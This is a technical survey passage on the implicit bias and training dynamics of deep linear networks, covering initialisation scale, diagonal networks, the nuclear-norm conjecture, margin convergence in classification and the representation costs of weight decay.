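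When Φ has low rank, the number of directions in which each layer can grow is bounded at every step. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (Yaras, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves this for whitened inputs and d × d layers, each initialised as a random orthogonal matrix multiplied by a small number ε. If Φ has rank r, gradient descent changes the singular directions of each layer only within a subspace of dimension 2r. Outside it, each layer keeps its original directions, which share one singular value that starts at ε and never grows. The dimension is 2r because the subspace has to hold the r input directions of Φ and the r output directions carried back through the initial weights.

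For example, with d = 30, r = 3 and three layers, 24 of the 30 singular values of the end-to-end matrix never exceed ε³ (0.001 for ε = 0.1) during training. The result holds for finite steps and any depth, but it requires the orthogonal initialization.

### Large or unequal starting weights

The strict order depends on starting near the saddle at the origin. Jacot and colleagues give each initial weight a variance of w^(−γ), where w is the width of the hidden layers. A wide network then starts close to a global minimum and far from any saddle if γ < 1, but close to a saddle and far from any minimum if γ > 1. With two layers, w = 10,000 and γ = 0.5, the distance to the nearest minimum is of order 0.1 and the distance to the nearest saddle is of order 10. At γ = 2 these distances are of order 1 and 0.01.

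When training starts near a minimum, the weights hardly need to move, so training is lazy and resembles linear regression, as in Du and Hu's wide networks. Jacot and colleagues tested the consequences on a 30 × 30 matrix of rank 1, with 20 per cent of its entries given. Lazy networks ended with almost full rank and predicted the missing entries no better than a matrix of zeros. The error approached zero for networks with small initial weights, which train in the rich regime.

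Small weights don't guarantee rich training, though, because the layers can also be unequal. Let δ be the conserved difference a² − b² in a direction's two-weight chain. Since (a² + b²)² = δ² + 4a²b², the learning curve becomes

ds/dt = √(δ² + 4s²) (ρ − s).

At δ = 0 this is the logistic equation. If |δ| is much larger than ρ, the square root is nearly constant and every direction follows ρ(1 − e^(−|δ|t)), as when training a single matrix. The directions then share one rate and are no longer learned in order. A larger |δ| speeds up learning, but gradient descent stays stable only if the step size shrinks in inverse proportion to |δ|, so the extra speed is of little use.

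*From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) solves the full matrix version exactly for two-layer networks with whitened inputs and initial weights that satisfy W_2ᵀW_2 − W_1W_1ᵀ = δI. The learning curves change continuously from logistic to exponential as |δ| grows. The paper also shows that wide layers with a common random initialisation approximately satisfy this condition.

Their solution also shows how an unequal start affects each layer. The large layer stays close to a multiple of the identity and does not reflect the task, while the small layer adapts to it. The trained weights are also more sensitive to noise. When the numbers of inputs and outputs are equal, adding random noise to the weights increases the loss in proportion to ‖W_1‖² + ‖W_2‖², apart from a constant. A direction of strength 1 contributes √(4 + δ²) to this sum, which is 2 for balanced layers and about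 10 at δ = 10.

Balance also has a drawback. If a balanced network has learned Φ and must now learn −Φ, gradient flow runs into the saddle at the origin and stops there. In simulations, rounding errors eventually let the network escape, after a long delay. With any nonzero δ, the flow avoids the saddle.

So far only the size of δ has mattered, because the starting weights were aligned with the target. In *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024), the weights must also turn. The model is f(x) = a w·x, with one hidden unit and a vector w of input weights, and the conserved quantity is δ = a² − ‖w‖². Let the target be a vector of length 1, and let w start at an angle to it whose cosine is 0.1. Three cases arise:

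- **δ = 100.** The output weight is about 10 and w is short. Because w is short it turns quickly, and a² changes only from about 100 to 100.01. Training is lazy and follows the path of linear regression.
- **δ = 0, from a small start.** First w turns towards the target while the output is still almost zero, and then both layers grow. Training is rich.
- **δ = −100.** Now w is long and a is small. Within a time of order 0.01, a adjusts to fit the target as well as the current direction of w allows, which leaves 99 per cent of the risk. After that w turns at a rate proportional to 1/|δ|, and its cosine with the target takes about 300 time units to reach 0.9. Training looks lazy at first and becomes rich much later.

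The same reasoning applies to networks with several outputs. The large layer stays nearly fixed, so training is lazy only if the small layer can fit the target by itself. Suppose there are more inputs than outputs and as many hidden units as outputs. If W_2 is large, W_1 can produce any end-to-end matrix. If W_1 is large, it passes on only part of the input space, and it may have to turn before the network can fit the target. Both papers report the reverse for networks that widen from input to output. Kunin and colleagues conclude that only balanced starts give rapid rich learning in linear networks, although unbalanced starts can speed it up in nonlinear ones.

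### Accuracy that rises, falls and recovers

A network's accuracy can change during a plateau, even though its loss barely does. In *The Accuracy Well*, Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) study classification, where the targets are vectors with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The network predicts the class with the largest output, so it can classify well even when all its outputs are tiny. They found that when the initial weights are very small, training accuracy rises early, then collapses, and recovers only when the loss begins to fall.

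For two layers, the linear equations that hold near the origin explain the rise and the collapse. Averaged over random starts, the network's strength along direction k is proportional to sinh(2ρ_k t). With ρ_k equal to 2, 1 and 0.5, the network's strengths at time 0.1 are in the ratio 4.1 : 2.0 : 1, almost the same as the 4 : 2 : 1 in Φ, so the network ranks the classes as the fully trained one would. By time 1.5 the ratio is 95 : 4.7 : 1. If the start was small enough, the loss has still not moved, but the strongest direction now dominates.

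A rank-one matrix sends every input to a multiple of the same output vector, so it can predict at most two classes, one for positive multiples and one for negative. When the top direction is unique, the network has to pass through this rank-one stage before the other directions grow. The exact aligned solution does not show the early rise, because it starts all directions at the same strength.

In an extreme case, each of p inputs is assigned one of p outputs at random. An output that n inputs share gives a direction of strength √n, so the strengths differ. Gusev and colleagues prove that, in the limit where the initial weights shrink to zero and then p and the width grow together, accuracy during training approaches 100 per cent, then falls towards 0, and finally returns towards 100 per cent. The recovery requires a width of more than about 0.63p, the number of outputs that a random assignment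 typically uses. In this problem the average network ranks the outputs correctly throughout training, but random fluctuations along the fast-growing directions outweigh the weaker directions and cause errors.

In the experiment with p = 512, the assignment used 328 outputs. A network with 512 hidden units returned to perfect accuracy, but networks with 8 and 64 units, which can't represent the target, finished with accuracy well below their early peak. If every input has its own output, all the strengths are equal, and a two-layer network's accuracy provably never falls. A three-layer network's accuracy did collapse on that task, which the theory doesn't yet explain.

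Gusev and colleagues also saw the collapse on MNIST, in linear networks with two and three layers and 512 hidden units, trained for 10,000 steps. A single matrix did not collapse, even when its initial weights were a billion times smaller than usual. For whitened inputs, they prove that a single matrix's accuracy can never drop by more than the final error rate. With three or more layers, the rise and the rank-one bottleneck follow from an argument that builds on the theorem of Jacot and colleagues, but for more than three layers the guarantee again holds only with probability one half. Gusev and colleagues prove recovery only for aligned starts, and no one has yet proved all three stages for a single random start.

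### After a single step

Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, look at the very first gradient step. Their network has one output and infinitely wide layers, scaled so that it can learn features. For each layer they compute the matrix K of inner products between the hidden representations of the n training examples. Before training, K is the same in every layer and equals K_x, the matrix of inner products between the inputs, divided by their dimension D. After one step of size η, hidden layer ℓ has

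K = K_x + (η²d_ℓ/n²) K_x y yᵀ K_x, with d_ℓ = ℓ(ℓ+1)(2ℓ+1)/6,

where y is the vector of targets. The new term has rank one and points along the correlation between inputs and targets, the same direction in which a network from a small start leaves the origin. Its size grows quickly with depth, since d_ℓ is 1 in the first layer, 5 in the second, 14 in the third and 30 in the fourth.

To test whether the change helps, Bhandarkar and Hanin fit a ridge regression to the updated representations. The new predictor is the old ridge predictor multiplied by a constant of at least 1, which undoes some of ridge's shrinkage but also amplifies noise. Whether this helps overall depends on the data. They use inputs with variance 1 in every direction except one, which has larger variance, and a target that depends partly on that direction.

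The step provably allows a lower test error than any ordinary ridge predictor under some conditions. With five times as many dimensions as examples and an additional variance of 10 along the special direction, it does so if the squared alignment between the target and that direction, divided by the noise variance, is between 0.13 and 0.48. Simulations with 1,000 examples in 5,000 dimensions matched the predicted errors. No step size improves on the best ridge predictor if the inputs vary equally in all directions or if the target has no component along the special direction.

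## Which interpolating solution does training select without weight decay?

Gradient descent on a linear regression, started from zero, ends at the minimum-norm interpolant. A deep linear network trained on the same data can end at a different one, depending on the size of the starting weights, how the layers are connected and the loss. An explicit formula identifies the solution that training selects in diagonal linear networks, but researchers have disagreed about whether such a formula exists for general matrices.

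### A formula for diagonal networks

In a diagonal linear network every weight matrix is diagonal, so each input has its own chain of weights and the chains meet only at the output. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analysed a two-layer version with squared error:

f(x) = Σ_i β_i x_i, where β_i = u_i² − v_i².

Here u_i² is a chain of two equal weights, and v_i² is a second chain that allows β_i to be negative. All the u_i and v_i start at the same value α. The network therefore initially computes zero for any α, but its weights don't start at the saddle at the origin.

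Let g_i be the derivative of the risk with respect to β_i. Gradient flow gives du_i/dt = −2g_i u_i and dv_i/dt = 2g_i v_i, so the product u_i v_i stays at α² and

β_i = 2α² sinh(s_i),

where s_i is −4 times the integral of g_i over the course of training. The vector g is always a combination of the training inputs, and so is s. In linear regression the weights themselves lie in the span of the inputs. In the diagonal network the numbers arcsinh(β_i/2α²) do instead. These numbers are the derivatives of

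Q_α(β) = α² Σ_i q(β_i/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

An interpolant minimises a convex function such as Q_α among all interpolants exactly when the function's gradient there is a linear combination of the inputs. So if the flow fits the data, it ends at the interpolant with the smallest Q_α.

For small z, q(z) is about z²/4, and for large z it grows like |z| ln|z|. When α is large, all the ratios β_i/α² are small and Q_α is proportional to the sum of squares, so the network selects the minimum-norm interpolant. When α is tiny, the logarithm is nearly the same for every non-zero β_i, and Q_α is nearly proportional to the sum of absolute values, Σ|β_i|.

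Take one example, x = (1, 2) with target 2. The interpolants are the points on the line β_1 + 2β_2 = 2. The smallest sum of squares is at (0.4, 0.8) and the smallest sum of absolute values at (0, 1). The formula gives these end points in between:

| Starting weight α | β_1 | β_2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 |
| 0.3 | 0.253 | 0.873 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 |

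Minimising the sum of absolute values tends to give sparse solutions, which have many zeros. This helps when few inputs matter. Woodworth and colleagues consider d Gaussian inputs of which only r affect the target. On the order of r log d examples are enough to predict well if the starting weights are tiny, but with large starting weights the network needs on the order of d examples, even though it fits the data just as perfectly.

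A sparse solution can fit the data and still differ from the true weights. If the true weights in the example are (2, 0), the target is again 2, and a network with tiny starting weights still ends near (0, 1). Chou and colleagues give the exact condition under which minimising the sum of absolute values recovers every vector with at most s non-zero entries. The condition concerns every non-zero vector z at right angles to all the inputs, which can be added to the weights without changing the outputs on the data. The absolute values of any s entries of z must sum to less than those of the remaining entries. In the example z = (2, −1), and the condition fails for s = 1 because 2 is larger than 1. Random inputs satisfy the condition with high probability once there are enough examples.

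### How small is small enough

In the table, β_1 shrinks in proportion to α only because the second input is twice as large as the first. If instead x = (1, 1.1) and the target is 1.1, the smallest sum of absolute values is still at (0, 1), but for small α the formula gives β_1 ≈ α^(2/11), which shrinks much more slowly. At α = 0.01 the flow ends at about (0.32, 0.71), and β_1 doesn't fall to 0.01 until α is about 10⁻¹¹. Woodworth and colleagues show that two-layer networks can need exponentially small initial weights to come close to the smallest sum, and they suggest that this is why experiments have had trouble reaching the small-α limit.

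A third layer changes this. With L ≥ 3 layers, β_i = u_i^L − v_i^L, and the same derivation gives

β_i = α^L [(1 − s_i)^(−L/(L−2)) − (1 + s_i)^(−L/(L−2))],

where s is again a combination of the inputs. The hyperbolic sine has become a power law. In the example with x = (1, 1.1), three layers bring β_1 down to 0.01 at α ≈ 0.024. The limits for tiny and for large α are the same as with two layers. Each added layer only makes the transition faster, which agrees with Gissin and colleagues' finding that most of the gain in separating the stages of learning comes with the third layer.

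Smaller starting weights also take longer to escape the saddle at the origin, so Woodworth and colleagues recommend the largest starting scale α that still gives good predictions. In their sparse regression problem, this α is extremely small when the number of examples is near the minimum needed for recovery, and it grows quickly with a few more examples.

Gradient flow in linear regression ends at the interpolant nearest to the start, but the diagonal network does not generally end at the interpolating weights u and v nearest to their starting values. Choosing the nearest weights would give the same two limits as Q_α, but it would approach the sum of absolute values at a polynomial rate in α even with two layers, so it differs from Q_α between those limits.

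### Unequal starting weights

Suppose the weights for input i start at αc_i, where c_i differs between inputs. When α is large, training the two-layer network selects the interpolating solution that minimises Σ β_i²/c_i². If the weights of the first input in the example start twice as large as those of the second, training ends at (1, 0.5) instead of (0.4, 0.8). As α tends to 0, the c_i have no effect in the limit, and the end point is still (0, 1).

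With three or more layers, the starting proportions affect even this limit. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved that such networks, from a general starting direction whose scale shrinks to zero, end at the interpolant that minimises a weighted sum,

Σ_i (t_i⁺ β_i⁺ + t_i⁻ β_i⁻),

where β_i⁺ and β_i⁻ are the positive and negative parts of β_i and the coefficients depend only on the starting direction. They explain the coefficients as distances. While all weights are tiny, the chain for input i grows at a speed given by the correlation between that input and the targets, and t_i⁺ is the distance it must cover before it affects the output. If the three weights of a chain all start near c, this distance is about 1/c.

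Suppose the first input's weights in the example start three times as large as the second's. The coefficients are then in the ratio 1/3 to 1. The network ends at the interpolant (2, 0) because its weighted sum is 2/3, compared with 1 for (0, 1). The first input's weights grow half as fast but have a third of the distance to cover, so they become large first and fit the example alone.

With more examples, the network starts using the inputs one at a time. Between additions, it refits the weights on the inputs already in use by least squares. These weights may return to zero but cannot change sign. The correlation between each unused input and the remaining error adds up over time, and the next input added is the first whose total reaches its threshold. Zhao and colleagues' theorem, which generalises a two-layer result by Pesme and Flammarion (2023), assumes that no two inputs reach their thresholds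 at the same moment.

### Finite steps and random batches

The formula for Q_α depends on u_i v_i staying constant, which is exactly true only for infinitely small steps. A gradient descent step of size η multiplies u_i by 1 − 2ηg_i and v_i by 1 + 2ηg_i, so it multiplies their product by 1 − 4η²g_i². With a small enough step, the product can only shrink. The network then ends roughly where gradient flow would have ended from smaller starting weights, reduced separately for each input.

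These separate reductions can make the solution less sparse. In the example with x = (1, 2), α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the first step multiplies the product by 0.84 for the first input and by 0.36 for the second, because the second input's gradient is twice as large. The second input, which the sparse solution uses, therefore loses more of its starting scale. Gradient descent ends at about (0.13, 0.94), whereas gradient flow ends at (0.10, 0.95).

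Stochastic gradient descent computes each gradient on a random mini-batch, which makes the products shrink further. Suppose two examples have gradients 3 and −3 with respect to β_i. The full gradient is zero, so a full-batch step leaves u_i v_i unchanged. With η = 0.05, two single-example steps, one on each example, multiply it by 0.91² ≈ 0.83. When the inputs vary about equally in all directions, this noise affects every input similarly, so it acts like a smaller α for the whole network. The noise disappears once the network fits every example, because each example's gradient is then zero.

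For two-layer diagonal networks, Pesme and colleagues (2021) proved that a continuous-time model of stochastic gradient descent ends at a sparser solution than gradient flow, and that the effect is stronger the more slowly the loss falls. For finite step sizes, Even and colleagues (2023) found that large steps help stochastic gradient descent recover sparse solutions but can hinder full-batch gradient descent, as in the example above.

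*Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) extends the analysis of finite steps to any depth. It proves that if all layers start with identical weights and the steps are below a certain bound, the weights themselves converge, with full batches or mini-batches. The end point minimises the same kind of function as under gradient flow, but with a perturbed initialisation. The perturbation depends on the whole path of training and is at most proportional to the step size. An earlier analysis that followed the flow step by step needed exponentially small steps for the same purpose.

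Noise added to the weights has a different effect, because it persists after the network has fitted the data. Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber (2025), in *Training Diagonal Linear Networks with Stochastic Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, compute each gradient at randomly perturbed weights. For whitened inputs and two layers, averaging over noise of variance τ² adds τ²(a² + b²) to the loss of each chain with weights a and b. This penalty balances the two weights and reduces a true strength ρ to ρ − τ², or to zero if ρ < τ². With τ² = 0.2, strengths of 2 and 0.1 become 1.8 and 0, so the network no longer interpolates.

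### The nuclear-norm conjecture

For full matrices, the natural counterpart of the sum of absolute values is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, conjectured that gradient flow on a two-layer factorisation, from a vanishingly small initialisation, ends at the interpolating matrix with the smallest nuclear norm. The conjecture covers any data that are linear measurements of an unknown matrix, whenever the limit exists and fits them. One example is matrix completion, where the task is to recover a matrix from some of its entries.

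They studied symmetric matrices X = UUᵀ, where U is square, so that the rank of X is unrestricted. Each measurement is the sum of the entries of X multiplied by those of a known symmetric matrix A_i. Under gradient flow,

dX/dt = −(GX + XG),

where G is a combination of the A_i whose coefficients are the current errors. If the A_i all commute, meaning that the order in which we multiply them doesn't matter, they share a set of eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue of X then behaves like one u_i² in a diagonal network, and Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture for starts at a small multiple of the identity.

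That proof does not cover matrix completion, where the measurement matrices need not commute. For a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix, the measurement matrix for the top-left entry has a single 1, in the top left, and the one for the off-diagonal entry has a 1 in each off-diagonal position. Multiplying them in one order gives a matrix whose only 1 is in the top right, while the other order puts it in the bottom left.

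The evidence for such cases was experimental. Gunasekar and colleagues measured 50 × 50 matrices of rank 2 with random matrices A_i. With 300 measurements, far fewer than the number of free entries, gradient descent from small weights recovered the matrix well. With 25 measurements recovery was impossible, but the solutions still had a low nuclear norm.

Width also matters in the commuting case. Woodworth and colleagues let the number k of hidden units in a two-layer factorisation grow while σ, the typical size of an entry of the initial end-to-end matrix, shrinks to zero. When the measurements commute, gradient flow minimises Q_μ of the singular values, where μ² is half the limit of σ√k. At k = 10,000 and σ = 0.01, μ is about 0.7, so the network is still far from nuclear-norm minimisation even though the entries of its initial end-to-end matrix are small.

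### Norm or rank?

In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) proved that, for commuting measurements, a factorisation of any depth ends at a minimum of the nuclear norm, under the same conditions on the start and the limit as for two layers. Deeper factorisations therefore do not always minimise a Schatten quasi-norm penalty, the sum of the singular values raised to a power p below 1, which favours low rank more strongly than the nuclear norm does.

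They also constructed a problem in which this end point is a matrix with two 1s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The matrix still fits the data if the two off-diagonal entries in the same rows and columns as the 1s change from 0 to ε. This changes the singular values from 1 and 1 to 1 + ε and 1 − ε. Their sum stays the same, but the sum of their p-th powers falls for any p between 0 and 1. With p = ½ and ε = 0.5, it falls from 2 to 1.93. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, the end point is not even a local minimum of the quasi-norm penalty.

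The experiments by Arora and colleagues were harder to reconcile with the nuclear norm. They completed 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10, starting from weights of size about 0.001. With many observed entries, networks of every depth came close to the minimum nuclear norm. With few, networks of every depth found solutions with a larger nuclear norm and a lower effective rank than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution. Effective rank is a continuous version of rank that equals 2 when a matrix has two equal singular values and is close to 1 when one is much larger than the other. The effect was stronger with three layers than with two, and three layers also reconstructed the missing entries considerably better. Results for four layers were indistinguishable from those for three. Arora and colleagues concluded that training favours low rank, and that earlier work seemed to support the nuclear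 norm because, with enough observations, minimising either one gives the same matrix.

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) uses a 2 × 2 matrix completion problem in which minimising a norm conflicts with minimising the effective rank. The matrix has rows (x, 1) and (1, 0), where x is the missing entry. The product of the two singular values is 1 for every x. At x = 0 both singular values are 1, the nuclear norm is 2 and the effective rank is 2. At x = 10 they are about 10.1 and 0.1, the nuclear norm is 10.2 and the effective rank is 1.06. Minimising any norm keeps x within a bounded range, but the effective rank approaches its lower limit of 1 only as |x| goes to infinity.

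Razin and Cohen proved that gradient flow on a factorisation of any depth can send the unobserved entry A_11 to infinity in absolute value. They assume balanced layers and an initial end-to-end matrix A with a positive determinant. The determinant A_11A_22 − A_12A_21 never changes sign under the flow, so A_11A_22 must stay larger than A_12A_21. As the fit improves, A_12 and A_21 approach 1 and A_22 approaches 0, so |A_11| must grow without bound. When half the sum of squared errors has fallen to 0.0001, |A_11| is already above 68. Every norm and quasi-norm of A diverges, and its effective rank approaches 1.

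The theorem applies only to starts with a positive determinant, which a random start has with probability one half under the usual symmetric distributions. Razin and Cohen's proof that the loss reaches zero covers only two-layer networks started at a multiple of the identity, but the loss also reached zero in their experiments at other depths.

The 2017 conjecture applies only when training has a limit, so strictly speaking it does not cover this problem. Changing the data slightly avoids the divergence. If the observed 0 becomes 0.01, the same argument implies that x must end at 100 or more, because the determinant is negative for any smaller x. The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0.01, where it equals 2.

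Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, give a direct counterexample to the claim that gradient flow selects the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. They complete a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix whose known entries are 1 at (1,3), R at (1,4) and (2,3), and their mirror images. With R = 100, the smallest possible nuclear norm is 400, which a rank-2 matrix achieves. The rank-one matrix vvᵀ with v = (1, 100, 1, 100) also fits the known entries, but its nuclear norm is 20,002. In the limit of vanishing initialization, gradient flow converges to the rank-one matrix.

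The reason is an algorithm that Li and colleagues call greedy low-rank learning, which resembles the greedy search that Jacot and colleagues conjectured. It runs gradient descent on matrices of rank 1, then rank 2 and so on, until it minimises the risk. It leaves zero and each later stopping point along the top eigenvector of the negative gradient, the direction in which the risk falls fastest. For symmetric two-layer factorisations, Li and colleagues proved three things:

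- If the top eigenvalue of the negative gradient at zero is positive and unique, gradient flow from a vanishing start follows the algorithm through its rank-one phase.
- If the rank-one phase ends at a minimum of the risk, and the risk is analytic, gradient flow ends there too. This covers the counterexample.
- Gradient flow follows a later phase if it arrives near the previous stopping point with a component along the top eigenvector that is not negligible compared with its other deviations.

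The third result assumes a condition on the path that nobody has proved for general problems, though simulations support it. On a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 with 30 per cent of the entries observed, gradient descent followed the algorithm's path more closely when the starting weights were smaller. For three or more layers, the proof covers only the early stage of training from a multiple of the identity, but there the path depends much less on how small the starting weights are.

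Diagonal networks violate the condition, and Zhao and colleagues point out that greedy low-rank learning doesn't describe them. The greedy algorithm always chooses the direction of steepest descent at the current point, whereas in a diagonal network an input that has been accumulating correlation since the start can overtake one with a larger current gradient. This dependence on accumulated correlation leads to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. The nuclear norm is the right criterion for commuting measurements, and the greedy account fits the known counterexamples, but neither covers every matrix problem. Even where the greedy account holds, training may not reach the lowest possible rank, because each phase builds on the one before.

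### Classification, where the weights never stop growing

In classification with labels y of 1 or −1, the usual losses, such as exp(−y f(x)), fall exponentially as the network's output f(x) grows in the direction of the label. These losses never reach zero, so once the network classifies every example correctly, scaling up its weights always reduces the loss further. Training therefore drives the weights to infinity, and only the direction of the end-to-end map can converge.

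A single layer converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier. Among classifiers of a given length, this is the one whose smallest value of y f(x) over the training examples is largest. According to Vardi, Ji and Telgarsky showed that fully connected deep linear networks with one output converge to the same direction if the loss goes to zero. They also proved that every layer except the last, which is a single row, approaches rank one.

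The reason is the conservation law from gradient flow, which keeps the difference W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} − W_lW_lᵀ constant. Both terms grow without bound, so the difference becomes negligible relative to them, and the layers become balanced even if they didn't start that way. The last layer is a row vector, so W_LᵀW_L has rank one. By balance, W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ must approach rank one with the same direction, and the argument continues down to the first layer. Each layer ends up passing a single direction to the next. The length of the end-to-end vector is then the product of the layers' norms, whatever its direction, so depth does not favour any direction.

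Depth does change the limit in diagonal networks. Vardi reports that a network with L diagonal layers favours a large margin relative to the quasi-norm with exponent 2/L, which encourages sparse classifiers. Unlike in regression, the size of the initial weights does not affect this limit.

Training approaches this limit very slowly, though. For a single layer, the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks like 1/log T after T steps, so halving it means squaring the number of steps. In *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when training stops at a loss of ε, as it must in practice. For diagonal networks with L layers and starting weights α, they found that the result depends on how ln(1/ε) compares with α^L. If ln(1/ε) is much smaller, the network finds the ordinary maximum-margin direction, as a single layer does.

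We can see the transition in the two-layer network with one example, x = (1, 2) with label 1. The weights again follow β_i = 2α² sinh(x_i s), where s now grows for ever. The table gives β_1/β_2, which is 0.5 for the ordinary maximum margin and 0 for the sparse one:

| Starting weight α | Loss 10⁻² | Loss 10⁻¹⁰ | Loss 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
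| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

At α = 10, the transition begins when ln(1/ε) is around 100, at a loss of roughly 10⁻⁴³. With three layers and the same α, it begins at a loss of around 10⁻⁴³⁴.

When ln(1/ε) and α^L are of similar size, Moroshko and colleagues show that the direction minimises the function Q from the regression case, which shifts from the sum of squares towards the sum of absolute values. The result requires the same examples to stay closest to the decision boundary during the transition, and in simulations where these examples changed, the path differed from the prediction. Even in tiny problems with moderate starting weights, the networks reached some of the theoretical limits only at losses far below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. At the losses where training normally stops, the direction lay between the extremes, and no general formula describes it.

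## What does weight decay on the layers ask of the whole network?

Without weight decay, the interpolant that a deep linear network reaches depends on the size and proportions of its starting weights. Weight decay penalises each layer separately, but in a network with L layers this amounts to penalising the sum of the singular values of the end-to-end matrix A, each raised to the power 2/L.

### The cheapest weights for a given matrix

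Many settings of the weights compute the same matrix, and their penalties differ. The representation cost of A is the smallest sum of squared weights that computes it:

R_L(A) = min { ‖W_1‖² + … + ‖W_L‖² : W_L…W_1 = A }.

We can minimise the penalised objective in two stages, by finding the cheapest weights for each A and then choosing the best A. Therefore

min_θ [C(W_L…W_1) + λ‖θ‖²] = min_A [C(A) + λR_L(A)].

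This holds for any loss, and multiplying the best weights together always gives a best matrix A. Weight decay on the layers is therefore equivalent to a penalty on A, and it remains to work out which penalty.

When two weights have a product of 6, the identity w_1² + w_2² = (w_1 − w_2)² + 2w_1w_2 shows that their sum of squares is smallest when they are equal. The network then computes 6x with a sum of squares of 12, compared with 13 for the weights (2, 3). With L weights whose product is a, the average of the squares is at least their geometric mean, |a|^(2/L), and equals it when the weights have the same magnitude. The smallest sum of squares is therefore L|a|^(2/L), which is about 9.9 for three weights computing 6x.

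Dai, Karzand and Srebro (2021), in *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks*, proved the matrix version. If every hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and the output, then

R_L(A) = L Σ_i σ_i^(2/L),

where the σ_i are the non-zero singular values of A. For two layers this is twice the nuclear norm, a fact that *Scalable Algorithms for Tractable Schatten Quasi-Norm Minimization* (2016) credits to work by Srebro, Rennie and Jaakkola from 2004. Shang, Liu and Cheng (2016), in *Unified Scalable Equivalent Formulations for Schatten Quasi-Norms*, extended such formulas to three and more factors. They were looking for easier ways to minimise the Schatten penalty, because a sum of squared weights is smooth everywhere and the nuclear norm has a kink wherever a singular value reaches zero.

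### Why the cost is a sum of powers

One half of the proof exhibits weights that achieve the cost. Write A = UΣVᵀ, where the diagonal matrix Σ holds the non-zero singular values and the columns of U and V are the output and input directions. Give every layer an equal share:

W_1 = Σ^(1/L) Vᵀ, W_2 = … = W_{L−1} = Σ^(1/L), W_L = U Σ^(1/L).

The product of the layers is A, and each layer's squared entries add up to Σ_i σ_i^(2/L). If the hidden layers are wider than the rank of A, we set the weights of the remaining units to zero.

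The other half shows that no weights can do better. The proof here is a slightly shortened version of the one in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2026). Take any weights with product A, and let σ_i(W) be the i-th largest singular value of W.

1. For every k, the product of the k largest singular values of A is at most the product of the k largest singular values of all the layers together. The k largest singular values multiply to the greatest factor by which a matrix can enlarge a k-dimensional volume, and A can't enlarge a volume by more than its layers do in succession.
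2. By a standard result on ordered sequences, inequalities of this kind for every k imply one for sums of powers. For any p > 0, Σ_i σ_i(A)^p ≤ Σ_i σ_i(W_1)^p ⋯ σ_i(W_L)^p.
3. Set p = 2/L. Each term on the right is then the geometric mean of the L numbers σ_i(W_1)², …, σ_i(W_L)², so it is at most their average. The squared singular values of a layer add up to its squared entries, so summing over i gives Σ_i σ_i(A)^(2/L) ≤ ‖θ‖²/L.

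For example, take the row (1, 2) followed by the column (2, 1). The squares of their entries add up to 10, and the end-to-end matrix has a single non-zero singular value, 5. Any two layers that compute this matrix have a sum of squares of at least 2 × 5 = 10, so these weights reach the minimum.

Among all weights that give the same end-to-end matrix, those with the smallest weight decay penalty are balanced, meaning that W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} = W_lW_lᵀ for every pair of adjacent layers. Weight decay adds −2λW_l to the gradient flow equation of each layer, so the differences W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} − W_lW_lᵀ, which stay constant without it, shrink in proportion to e^(−4λt). With λ = 0.01 they halve about every 17 units of time, regardless of the data.

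### Shrinking and cutting off

Suppose one matrix has singular values 1 and 1 and another has 2 and 0. With a single layer, the weight decay penalty is 2 for the first and 4 for the second, so it favours spreading strength over many directions. With two layers, the penalty is the same for both. With three layers, the sums of the singular values raised to the power 2/3 are 2 and about 1.59, so the penalty is lower when the strength is concentrated in one direction.

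The table gives σ^(2/L), the contribution of one direction before multiplying by L:

| Layers | σ = 0.01 | σ = 1 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1 | 2.52 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 1 | 1.03 |

Ongie and Parhi (2026) note in *Representation Costs in Data Science* that in a very deep network the penalty on a direction is nearly the same at any nonzero strength, so the sum of these penalties approaches the rank. For L > 2 the penalty is not convex, so the penalised problem can have local minima of different ranks.

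To see the effect on a fitted matrix, take whitened inputs and the best linear map Φ with strengths 2, 1 and 0.5. Kamber and Parhi prove that the best penalised matrix has the same singular directions as Φ. (They divide the sum of squared weights by L, so their λ corresponds to Lλ in the formulas here.) Each direction can therefore be treated separately, by choosing the s that minimises (ρ − s)² + λL s^(2/L). At λ = 0.25 the global minimum has these strengths:

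| Layers | ρ = 2 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.79 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.85 | 0 | 0 |

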